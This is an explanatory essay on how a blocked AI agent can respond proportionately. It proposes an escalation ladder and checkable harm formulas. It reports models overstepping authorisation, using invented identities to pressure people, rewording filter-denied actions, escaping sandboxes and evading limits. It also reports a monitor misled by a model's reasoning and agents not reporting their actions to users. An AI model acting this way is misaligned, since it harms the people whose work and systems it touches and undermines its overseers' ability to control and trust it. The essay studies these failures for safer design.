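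Training can also teach a model to stop. Anthropic built exercises in which a legitimate obstruction made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The released model's training also penalised unnecessary questions to the user, which may have made the problem worse, given how often agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped without asking.

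Rewards for completing tasks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. During Mythos 5's training, mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0%, but they should have become more common if training had steadily reinforced such reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause.

Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Many of its training tasks were simulations, so the guess had some basis. If the model believed it, the over-response was a mistake of fact, like that of the *Vincennes* crew, who mistook an airliner for a fighter.

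Several experiments count against this. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the rest of the run, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the company edited the record of the run to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the UK AISI tests and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. It found similar results in other companies' models.

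The stated belief therefore seems to be partly an excuse, but it can't be only that, because Mythos 5 stood down when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The evidence fits a model that needs far more proof that people are real than that they are not. The rules for ships require a crew in doubt to assume that there is a risk of collision, and this model did the reverse.

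The excuse that nothing is real can also mislead the software companies use to monitor their agents. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half of them.

**Unclear authority.** None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in bounds, and UK AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. For Opus 4.7, this explanation fits well. The model's reasoning shows that it knew the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Anthropic reran the incident with different clues added:

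| Clue added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator that access is prohibited | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a clear prohibition stopped the model completely. The lack of a prohibition doesn't excuse the model's actions, though. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted. It could work out the right answer when asked, but in the reruns the question of authorisation came up in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

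A clear refusal has less effect on Mythos 5 than on Opus 4.7. Anthropic tested how the models would have behaved with an automatic filter that checks each proposed action and denies the dangerous ones. After a denial, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the filter also denied. These limited experiments suggest that clearer instructions would fix much of Opus 4.7's problem but much less of Mythos 5's.

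Impossible tasks make all three causes worse. In some of the UK AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Other agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so removing impossible tasks would help but would not be enough.

### How far the tests apply to ordinary use

The most serious incidents happened after testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and asked the agents to attack something. Anthropic's runs were also long, lasting 10 to 34 hours. The company found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and UK AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Mythos 5's nine bad runs out of 43 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a customer's agent will invent false identities.

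After the first incidents came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its own tests, training and other internal runs and found no other case as serious. This is good evidence that such cases were rare inside the company, although an earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four cases. It is weaker evidence that they were rare among customers, whose agents more often have access to real accounts and files.

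Switching off a filter lets a model's attempts go through but doesn't change what it tries to do. Tests without filters therefore help show how a model behaves in situations the filters don't cover. For example, a filter against hacking would probably not react to an agent that breaks a colleague's lock on a spreadsheet.

In its closest test of this situation, Anthropic gave models simulated jobs in software engineering, data work and system administration. None of the jobs assigned hacking, but the models could not finish them without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a concrete attempt to get out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. The newer Opus 5 did so in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Another AI system designed the situations to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in real work.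 The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves, because every model faced the same kind of pressure.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognise tests more often. In Anthropic's recreation of the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. They also stated less often that the setting was fake, which favours the training explanation. But they may have recognised the test without saying so, since Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Mythos 5 found that its awareness of being tested was significant and not always put into words.

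The evidence on smaller oversteps applies much more directly to ordinary use. AuthorizationBench tested models anyone can buy on everyday tasks such as email, travel and shopping, and Anthropic saw Claude work around restrictions both in tests and when its own staff used it. A company that gives an agent access to shared files has good reason to plan for the agent breaking locks and using other people's passwords, even if it never sees anything like the July incident.

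## Choosing the steps for an AI agent

An AI agent that finds a spreadsheet locked could follow graduated response rules like those for satellites, ships, machines near people, or armed forces. These rules differ in who bears the consequences of an obstruction and in how drastic a response they allow.

| | Satellites | Ships | Robots and cars | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Probability of collision | Bearing, passing distance and time left | Distance, speed and stopping distance | Conduct that shows a hostile act or hostile intent |
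| Unknown identity | Rarely matters, because any collision would be ruinous | If in doubt, assume a risk of collision | Assume a person, or something stationary | Assume a civilian, and judge by conduct |
| Who bears the cost | The operator that moves | The give-way ship first, then both ships | The machine's owner, and anyone stuck behind it | The forces at first, then the other party |
| Last step | An avoidance manoeuvre | Whatever manoeuvre will best prevent a collision | A stop | Lethal force |
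| Who authorises it | The operator, sometimes through automatic software | The crew, or software that a person can override | The machine's own software, though a person often authorises the restart | The soldier on the spot, within rules that commanders set |
| Stepping down | The operator cancels the manoeuvre if better data lower the risk | The ship resumes its course once the other is past and clear | The machine restarts once the person has moved away or the fault has gone | Force ends when the hostile act or intent ends |

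Satellites, ships, robots and cars mostly yield by moving, slowing down or stopping, and bear the burden themselves. Only armed forces deliberately harm the other party. None of the four yielding systems measures whether it has permission, which is what an agent most needs to know. A car gets more information about an obstruction as it approaches, but examining a locked file for longer may not reveal whether an agent is allowed to open it.

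### The case for yielding

An agent, like an unmanned checkpoint barrier, has no life to defend. For example, if a lock keeps it from reading the quarterly figures, the sales manager gets them late and someone can run the agent again the next day.

The obstruction may also be there for a good reason. A fallen branch has no purpose, but people usually set up locks, spending limits and access rules to stop something, possibly including the agent. Suppose the finance team has locked the quarterly file while auditors check it. An agent that bypasses the lock and corrects a figure spoils the audit, even if the correction is right.

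A bad rule does more damage when many copies of an agent follow it. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, each copy encounters one lock a day, and a rule lets it break any lock more than an hour old. If the rule is wrong 1% of the time, the copies destroy 100 people's work on the first day. An employee following the same rule would make this mistake two or three times a year, and someone would probably point it out after the first.

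### Anyone can stall an agent that always yields

The main argument against yielding comes from traffic. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, to pedestrians and cars. Pedestrians usually give way, even when they have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. With a driverless car they no longer have that worry, so anyone can make it stop by stepping out, provided it has room to brake. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball says that riding in one would be like driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds.

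A simple version of the game shows how little doubt a pedestrian needs. Let T be the seconds a pedestrian saves by going first, L the cost of a collision measured in seconds, and q the chance that the car doesn't yield. Going first pays if (1 − q)T is greater than qL, or

q < T/(T + L)

If q, the chance that the car won't yield, is zero, going first is always better. If going first saves 10 seconds and a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, waiting is better even when q is only 1 in 100,000.

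Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a strategy of this kind on a car. When the car's path conflicted with a pedestrian's, the software chose at random between full and half speed. The probability of choosing half speed rose as the two got closer but never reached 100%. For safety, the car moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger could stop it instantly by releasing a handle. Each of 27 people crossed in front of it 20 times.

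The pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. They behaved as if a collision were as bad as losing about 3 seconds, which is plausible for a car that slow. On that basis, someone who could save 10 seconds should wait only if the car is at least 77% likely to keep going. Soni and Fox think people were partly avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, and that small, frequent penalties like this could replace the threat of a real collision. The experiment didn't include a car that always yielded, so it doesn't show that the strategy gets a car through faster.

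Its best evidence for Millard-Ball's prediction is an unintended result of the experiment's design. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without a guaranteed stop. Outside the laboratory, Carolyn Marvin's habit of blocking delivery robots in Philadelphia shows that this is easy to do, though not how common it is.

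The same could happen to an agent if a colleague who dislikes the new reporting system kept the spreadsheet open all day. An agent that occasionally broke locks would discourage this, but only among people who stall on purpose and know about the threat. Most locks probably belong to crashed programs, which the threat can't affect, and to colleagues who are using the file and would lose their work.

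It is better to make stalling pointless by other means. Millard-Ball suggests keeping traffic moving with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, which leave the car as cautious as before. Similarly, a company can make its file locks expire after an hour without activity and have agents report every long obstruction to someone who can ask the colleague about it. Each report is also a small, frequent penalty like those Soni and Fox have in mind, and it does no harm to a colleague who has a good reason for the obstruction.

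### Deadlock and delay

Two agents that always yield can block each other. Suppose one has locked the sales file and needs the exchange rates, while the other has locked the exchange rates and needs the sales file. If both keep their locks and wait, they will wait forever. An agent should therefore release its own locks before it waits for another agent's.

Identical agents that retry at the same fixed interval will also keep colliding, much as the delivery robots in Chicago all rerouted at once. Waiting a random time makes repeated collisions unlikely. If two agents each pick one of ten one-minute slots at random, they have a one in ten chance of picking the same slot, and a one in a thousand chance of doing so three times in a row.

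Clearing a larger jam requires someone who can see all the agents together. During the San Francisco power cut, some stopped robotaxis blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. A company with many agents needs a list of which agent is waiting for which.

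Waiting can also hurt people who have no part in the dispute. Suppose an agent orders insulin for a care home, and on Friday afternoon the pharmacy's website rejects its password. If the agent waits until Monday, a resident may run out. Such harm is the strongest objection to yielding, but it doesn't justify breaking into the pharmacy's system. The agent should skip the waiting steps and immediately alert a nurse, who can solve the problem by phone in minutes. The harm from delay should determine how soon the agent calls a person and whom it calls. For cases where no person could act in time, the system's owner can set up an emergency route in advance and record every use of it.

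### A ladder for a blocked agent

The yielding model therefore suits an agent, as long as it has time limits and always ends with a person finding out. The time limits in the ladder below are examples and assume a routine task due the same day.

| Step | Entry condition | Time limit | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the instruction | Something blocks the task | One minute | Treating a goal as permission for any means |
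| 2. Wait | The obstruction may clear by itself, and delay harms nobody | 10 minutes | Waiting for a refusal to change |
| 3. Retry | The failure looks temporary, and repeating the request is harmless | Three attempts in 15 minutes | Altering the request until one version gets through |
| 4. Identify itself and ask the other party | An ordinary way to reach them exists | One message, 30 minutes | Pressing them, or taking silence as consent |
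| 5. Use another authorised route | The principal or the resource's owner already allows it | 15 minutes | Confusing access with permission |
| 6. Ask the principal | No authorised route remains, or the agent's authority is in doubt | Until the last moment the task can wait | Asking after acting |
| 7. Stop safely and report | The principal says stop, or nobody answers in time | At once | Leaving work half done, or reporting it as finished |

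Later steps demand more of people's attention but aren't more harmful. An agent doesn't have to take the steps in order. The finance director's refusal won't go away by itself, so the agent should go straight from checking its instruction to asking the sales manager. If the obstruction is a fee, the agent should also ask the sales manager, unless the manager has already approved a budget.

To check the instruction, the agent asks what it covers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

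A retry must repeat the same request. An agent that slightly changes a denied request and sends it again is looking for a gap in the restriction, as Claude Mythos 5 did when a filter blocked it. Even an identical request can do damage. A payment that timed out may have gone through, so the agent should check before retrying to avoid paying twice. The retry limit should also apply to the whole task, since three attempts at each of twenty methods makes sixty attempts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistence gives long-running models more chances to take unwanted actions. The company paused its limited internal use of one such model after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed.

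When an agent contacts the other party, it should disclose that it is an AI agent, name its principal, explain what it needs and by when, and include a way to reach a person. The agent in the UK AISI incident instead used invented identities to pressure a maintainer.

Using another route is the step most open to abuse, because almost any workaround can be described as another route. For example, an agent looking up exchange rates is authorised to use a free public table but not a colleague's password. Anthropic found Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, neither of which anyone had authorised. A useful test is whether the person who set up the obstruction would object to seeing the agent take the route.

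*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia's Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts agents by how much they involve their users. It includes two examples of asking the principal, in this case the user. One agent meets a paywall and notifies its user, who decides to skip the article. Another works alone for longer but still asks when it needs sign-in details that only the user has. The essay leaves open when an agent should ask.

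For a task with a deadline, an agent can easily calculate the latest useful time to ask, which is much like a satellite operator's commitment point. If the figures are due at 5 p.m., the manager usually takes an hour to reply and the remaining work takes 20 minutes, the agent must ask by 3.40 p.m., even if it hasn't finished the earlier steps.

To stop safely, the agent saves its work in a file of its own, releases its locks and cancels anything pending. Its report should list what it finished, what blocked it and what it tried. Under the step-down rule, if the lock that blocked it clears, the agent checks whether anyone has changed the file in the meantime, then returns to normal work. Any special permission it received for this obstruction ends at that point.

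### How many questions people can answer

Asking the principal works only if the principal reads the question. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people could avoid most questions by writing rules in advance. 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated agent through the same 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the day's tasks.

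One group approved or denied every action. In another group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | User decides every action | AI model reviews first | User writes rules |
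|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Out-of-scope actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in blocking remained statistically significant against the people who decided every action, but not against the AI-review group.

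The approval rates in the table aren't quite comparable, because the rule writers saw questions only where they had chosen "ask". But this can't explain the whole result. Even if every automatic block is counted as a refusal, 60% of the out-of-scope actions went ahead for the rule writers, compared with 40% for people who decided on each action individually.

Yan calls these actions "overreach", but a user who approves $12 of travel insurance has authorised the purchase, and the agent was right to ask. More worryingly, the rules brought the results no closer to what people had said beforehand they wanted than the AI model's review did. Participants in all three groups also felt highly in control, so a company can't use user satisfaction to tell whether its permission system works.

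Rules cut the number of questions by about 40%, but the time saved was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Each question took about eight seconds to answer. At that rate, approving 500 actions a day would take a user more than an hour, so rules would save far more time, as Yan expects. But a rule saves time only if it allows or blocks actions without asking. All the private-information actions in the study were out of scope, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known that all these actions were out of scope, which is a good reason to offer narrower rules. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to one recipient, the system could propose a rule that allows messages to that recipient only.

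The study was one short session with no real money or data at stake. People may be more careful with their own bank accounts, or less careful after answering many questions.

Software outside the model should also check the agent's actions against the rules, because a ladder written only in the agent's instructions could fail. Yan describes a safety researcher who told her agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting her real emails anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Yan built a checker that uses an AI model to sort tools by their likely consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Referring doubtful cases to the user cut this to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Ordinary file permissions are cruder but much harder to get wrong, and should protect anything the agent must never touch.

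### When nobody answers

The agent should not treat silence as permission. The pilots of Iran Air 655 may never have understood that the *Vincennes* was calling them, and a sales manager who doesn't reply may be on a plane. If the time limit passes without a reply, the agent should stop safely, even if it is fairly sure that the manager would have agreed.

An agent must be able to stop without waiting for an answer from its principal, because the fault that blocks the agent can also cut off contact between them. Axios reported that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Similarly, if a company's login system fails, its agents may lose access to both the spreadsheet and the chat program they would use to ask for help.

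People often fail to answer because there are too few of them. The driverless-car researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble in San Francisco looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. Someone who needs two minutes per question can answer 30 an hour. If 50 agents each ask one question an hour, the backlog grows by 20 every hour, and the last agents in the queue get answers too late. Agents that meet the same obstruction should therefore send one joint question, and the company should plan its staffing for a day when everything fails at once. For urgent tasks such as the insulin order, the rule also needs to name a second person to contact.

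Yan proposes an exception for reversible actions, in which the agent announces what it is about to do and gives the user a short countdown to cancel. This is reasonable when only the user's own property is at risk, such as a folder the agent is about to reorganise. It would be a bad way to deal with a colleague's lock, because the colleague would lose the work but only the user could cancel.

### What the other party may have to bear

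The ladder places a small burden on other people, since someone has to read the agent's message, but this is acceptable because they can ignore it. Ten messages are harder to ignore, and a threat to complain to their boss is harder still, so the ladder allows one message and no pressure.

An agent should not impose anything more on its own authority, so it should not break locks, avoid fees, deceive people or delete their files. If the lock really does belong to a crashed program, an IT administrator can remove it, and the agent should find one. The administrator then has to judge whether the harm is proportionate. Numerical limits can make that judgment easier.

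The other party may be doing damage. If a second agent keeps overwriting the sales figures, for example, the first agent can stop writing, save a copy and report the problem. It can also restrict access to anything that belongs to its principal and that it has authority to control, such as a draft it has shared. Someone with authority over both agents should decide whether to shut down the second agent or lock its account, because the second agent may have the correct figures.

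### The guidance from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should not check in or ask questions more than a simple task requires, and should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked to. Anthropic penalised unnecessary questions when training Mythos 5, and may have overcorrected.

For cases in between, under the constitution, Claude should weigh how likely and how reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. The constitution also holds unrequested actions to a higher standard and treats harm Claude does directly as generally worse than harm someone else does with its help. Breaking a colleague's lock is both unrequested and direct. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so, as in the last step of the ladder. But Anthropic doesn't regard an unhelpful response as automatically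 safe, so an agent that stops at every lock would also fall short.

According to its web page, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers the company's general-access models but doesn't fully fit some specialised ones. Anyone deploying one of those can't assume it follows the same guidance.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec relies more on ranking instructions. Its fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, the product developer's, and the user's. If two of the fixed rules conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. This is close to the ladder's distinction between choosing a route and having permission to take it.

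OpenAI replaced the 2025 Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Blocked agents often face difficult cases, and he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in such cases.

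Suppose the agent opens the spreadsheet and finds an unsigned note that reads "Do not edit". In OpenAI's 2025 ranking, text that an agent finds in a file has no authority unless someone higher up has given it some. This protects agents from instructions planted by an attacker, but an agent that applied it mechanically would ignore the note and edit the file. Anthropic tells Claude to be warier of unverified messages that loosen its limits than of those that tighten them. This guidance is about messages supposedly from the business deploying Claude, but the reasoning also suits obstructions, because an agent that obeys a false "go ahead" can destroy someone's work, while one that obeys a false "stop" loses some time.

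Anthropic's approach lets anyone stall an agent by leaving a note, but the ladder limits the damage because the agent takes the note to the sales manager, who can find out who wrote it. An agent that follows OpenAI's ranking can reach the same result if it treats the note as evidence of what the manager would want and asks the manager.

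## Writing proportionality as a rule that can be checked

An agent that only waits, asks or stops rarely needs to calculate whether its response is proportionate. But a company might authorise an agent to end stuck programs on its servers, and ending a program can destroy someone's work. The instruction "act proportionately" doesn't specify a calculation, so the agent's designer has to replace it with inequalities and decide which numbers go into them.

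### Three tests and a cap

For each response a that the agent could make, the designer needs these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability that the other party is innocent, on the evidence the agent has |
| s(a) | Probability that the response works |
| B(a) | Expected harm that the response prevents, compared with doing nothing, minus any cost to the agent's own side |
| h(a) | Harm to others if the other party is innocent |
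| g(a) | Harm to others if it is not (harm to a hostile party may count for less) |
| H(a) | Expected harm to others: p·h(a) + (1 − p)·g(a) |

A response that harms anyone must then satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Success:** s(a) ≥ m
- **Necessity:** H(a) − H(b) ≤ k[B(a) − B(b)], for every less harmful response b
- **Proportionality:** H(a) ≤ k·B(a)
- **Cap:** h(a) ≤ M

Here m is the lowest acceptable chance of success, k is the most harm the agent may do to others for each unit of harm it prevents, and M is the most harm it may do to an innocent party. If several responses pass, the agent takes the one that prevents the most harm, because if it took the least harmful one, it would always wait. *Right-to-Act* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI decisions, calls this kind of rule "non-compensatory" because doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing another.

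*Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, tests necessity by comparing the extra harm of each option with its extra benefit. If one response inflicts 10 units of harm to avert 10, and another inflicts 15 to avert 14, the second does five more units of harm for only four more of benefit. A rule that asks only whether a milder response works about as well, with a fixed margin for "about", can permit severe harm for a small benefit. Suppose a defender has a 90% chance of surviving by killing an attacker and an 85% chance by disarming her, which would break her rib. If a milder option must work equally well to count, the defender may kill her for a five-point better chance of surviving. A five-point margin would rule out killing in this case, but would allow it if disarming had an 84% chance.

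When doing nothing is an option, any response that passes the necessity test also passes the proportionality test, because the necessity test already includes a comparison with doing nothing. The separate proportionality test matters when every option does harm. In one of Lazar's cases, an attacker is about to break the wrist of a man standing on a pressure pad. If the man keeps his foot on the pad, a dart kills the attacker. If he lifts it, another dart puts the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot passes the necessity test, but whether it is proportionate still depends on how a year in hospital compares with a broken wrist.

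The success test is the least important of the three, since the chance of success already affects B. It mainly rules out actions that are very unlikely to work. Suppose an agent could email 25 people, taking a minute of each person's time, for a 1% chance of solving its problem. With k at one-fifth, the emails pass the proportionality test if at least 12,500 minutes are at stake. But an estimate of 1% is usually a guess, and requiring at least a 10% chance of success avoids relying on it.

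The value of k is a moral choice. According to *Moral Sunk Costs*, also by Lazar, philosophers who discuss runaway trolleys often assume that saving five people can justify at most one expected death. That ratio gives k = 1/5, a reasonable starting point for a party who may well be innocent. For a known attacker, k could be greater than one.

### The locked file

Suppose an agent must update a spreadsheet before a deadline, but an unknown process has locked the file. There is a 90% chance that a colleague is using the file and a 10% chance that a crashed program left the lock behind. The company has authorised the agent to end processes, but the agent must still decide whether it should end this one.

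All costs are in minutes of people's time. Missing the deadline costs the sales manager 120 minutes. Asking takes five minutes of someone's time. Ending the process always frees the file, but if a colleague is using it, they lose three hours of unsaved work. That makes the expected harm 0.9 × 180, or 162 minutes. The chance that each response frees the file in time depends on how long is left:

| Response | Four hours left | One hour left | Five minutes left | Expected harm to others |
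|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 86% | 45% | 9% | None |
| Ask | 95% | 80% | 40% | 5 minutes |
| End the process | 100% | 100% | 100% | 162 minutes |

With an hour left, waiting prevents 54 minutes of expected harm and asking prevents 96. Asking passes the necessity test because it causes five minutes of harm, which is less than a fifth of the difference (8.4 minutes). Ending the process prevents 24 minutes more than asking, which would justify at most 4.8 minutes of extra harm, but it causes 157, so it fails the necessity test. It also fails the proportionality test, where the limit is 24 minutes. The agent should therefore ask.

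With four hours left, asking improves the chance of success too little to justify interrupting anyone, so the agent waits and repeats the calculation later. It should still ask if only five minutes are left.

The answer also changes with the chance that the process is legitimate. Without the cap, the tests give:

| Time left | Wait | Ask | End the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours | Above 78% | 3% to 78% | Below 3% |
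| One hour | Never | Above 5% | Below 5% |
| Five minutes | Never | Above 11% | Below 11% |

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a similar pair of thresholds for LookOut, a Microsoft program that offered to add meetings from emails to a calendar. LookOut did nothing when the estimated probability that the user wanted help was low, asked when it was intermediate and acted when it was high. The thresholds depended on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a user concentrating on something else would find an unwanted calendar more annoying, so the program needed a higher probability before opening one.

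For the locked file, the threshold for ending the process is hard to reach. With an hour left, the agent would need evidence about 160 times as likely if the program had crashed as if a colleague were still working. A day without activity and an owner who has logged out might together be enough, but a lock that is only an hour old would not be.

### What the cap prevents

The three tests use expected harm, so very high stakes can justify a severe response even when the other party is probably innocent. The table below shows this for the same file, with five minutes left, a 90% chance that the process is legitimate, and a cap of 30 minutes of harm to an innocent party.

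| Change to the example | The three tests alone | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ask | Ask |
| Missing the deadline wastes 40 hours of work | End | Ask |
| The other 10% is malware that would destroy 500 hours of work, not a crashed program | End | Ask |
| The same malware, but the agent can also pause the process, costing a colleague 10 minutes | Pause | Pause |
| Automatic saving limits a colleague's loss to 15 minutes | End | End |

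(For the malware, the table assumes that asking exposes it 40% of the time and pausing always stops it.)

If the chance of malware were only 1%, a threat to 5,000 hours of work would still justify ending the process. An agent could keep lowering the probability and raising the stakes, with both estimates little more than guesses. The cap doesn't depend on p, so a biased estimate can't justify exceeding it. This matters for models that, like Claude Mythos 5, are too ready to assume that nobody real will be hurt.

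Lazar's *Risky Killing* gives a different reason for caution, arguing that killing an innocent person is worse if the killer took a greater risk that the victim was innocent, because this shows more disrespect and makes people less secure. That supports a smaller k when p is high. A flat cap goes further, since it applies even when the agent is almost certain that nobody innocent is involved.

The cap has a drawback. Many people would sacrifice three hours of a colleague's work to save 40 hours of work, but the agent is not allowed to. However, the cap limits only what the agent does on its own authority. It can still phone an administrator, who is allowed to end the process, and when 40 hours of work could be lost, the tests would already have required it to ask four hours earlier.

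The cap also gives designers a reason to provide milder responses. Once the agent can pause the suspected malware, ending the process fails the necessity test even without the cap, because it adds very little protection and much more expected harm. For the cap, h should be a pessimistic estimate, such as the most unsaved work a colleague could lose, because an average understates the worst cases.

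### Limits and timers

If an agent repeats the tests every minute, small changes in its estimates can make it switch back and forth between actions. Suppose the tests allow it to pause a suspicious program when the chance of malware is above 20%, and its successive estimates are 18%, 21%, 19%, 22% and 17%. With a single limit, the agent pauses and resumes the program twice in five minutes.

Engineers usually prevent this with separate limits for stepping up and stepping down. If a slightly late response is tolerable, the gap should be above the 20% limit, so that the agent pauses at 30% and resumes at 20%. If the gap is below the limit, so that the agent pauses at 20% and resumes at 10%, it may continue to burden someone after the tests have stopped justifying it. Clear evidence, such as the program's owner coming forward, should end the pause at once.

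Timers should mostly make responses milder. A pause might expire after 15 minutes unless a person renews it. LookOut apologised and disappeared if the user didn't answer its question, and it waited longer before doing so when the user was more likely to want help. A minimum time on each step is also useful because it gives a mild response a chance to work before the agent considers a harsher one.

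*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares AI agents to operating systems, lists a stop signal with a grace period among the controls that agents still need. The agent could do the same with the program that has the file locked, telling it to close and giving it time to do so. A well-behaved program would save the colleague's work first.

### Extra weight for what cannot be undone

An irreversible mistake also limits later corrections. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that the harm from an early irreversible action in a long task includes everything that follows from it. A designer can make a simple allowance for this by multiplying irreversible harm by a fixed factor. In the example with automatic saving, ending the process still permanently destroys up to 15 minutes of work. If the designer counts that loss double, the expected harm rises from 13.5 minutes to 27, which is over the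 limit of 24, so the agent asks instead of ending the process.

Researchers in reinforcement learning worked on this problem before AI agents had access to people's files. A side-effect penalty reduces an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings more than it needs to. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), the penalty grows as the agent makes more situations unreachable. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can never return to a situation where the file exists. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes a related measure, attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes that would make the agent less able to pursue a range of other goals.

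A big advantage of these penalties is that they work without a list of everything that could go wrong. But they measure what the agent can still reach or achieve, which may differ from what matters to the people affected. A large enough reward can outweigh any penalty, so designers also need something like a cap.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how later work moved the idea into software that checks an agent's actions before they happen. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, which looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and blocks the action if the lowest score is below 0.8. Agents earned a higher average task score with this check in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of task. The two models that did best without it scored lower with it in five of their six combinations.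 Task scores don't measure prevented harm, but a customer may well want something irreversible, such as a cancelled booking, so it makes more sense to give irreversibility extra weight than to forbid irreversible actions outright.

Reversibility is also hard to define. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent's principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. If the agent edits a file and a colleague then adds a paragraph, restoring the old copy undoes the edit but also deletes the colleague's paragraph.

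Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes, from actions that change nothing to actions that nobody can undo. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI model, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were stricter. The classification treats an unrecognised action as irreversible, which is a sensible default given this much disagreement.

Treating reversible actions more leniently can also backfire. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents that had incomplete information. In one condition, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action could be undone. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A colleague who never learns that an agent changed a file is unlikely to restore the old version, so the rule should be more lenient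 only if the agent reports what it did.

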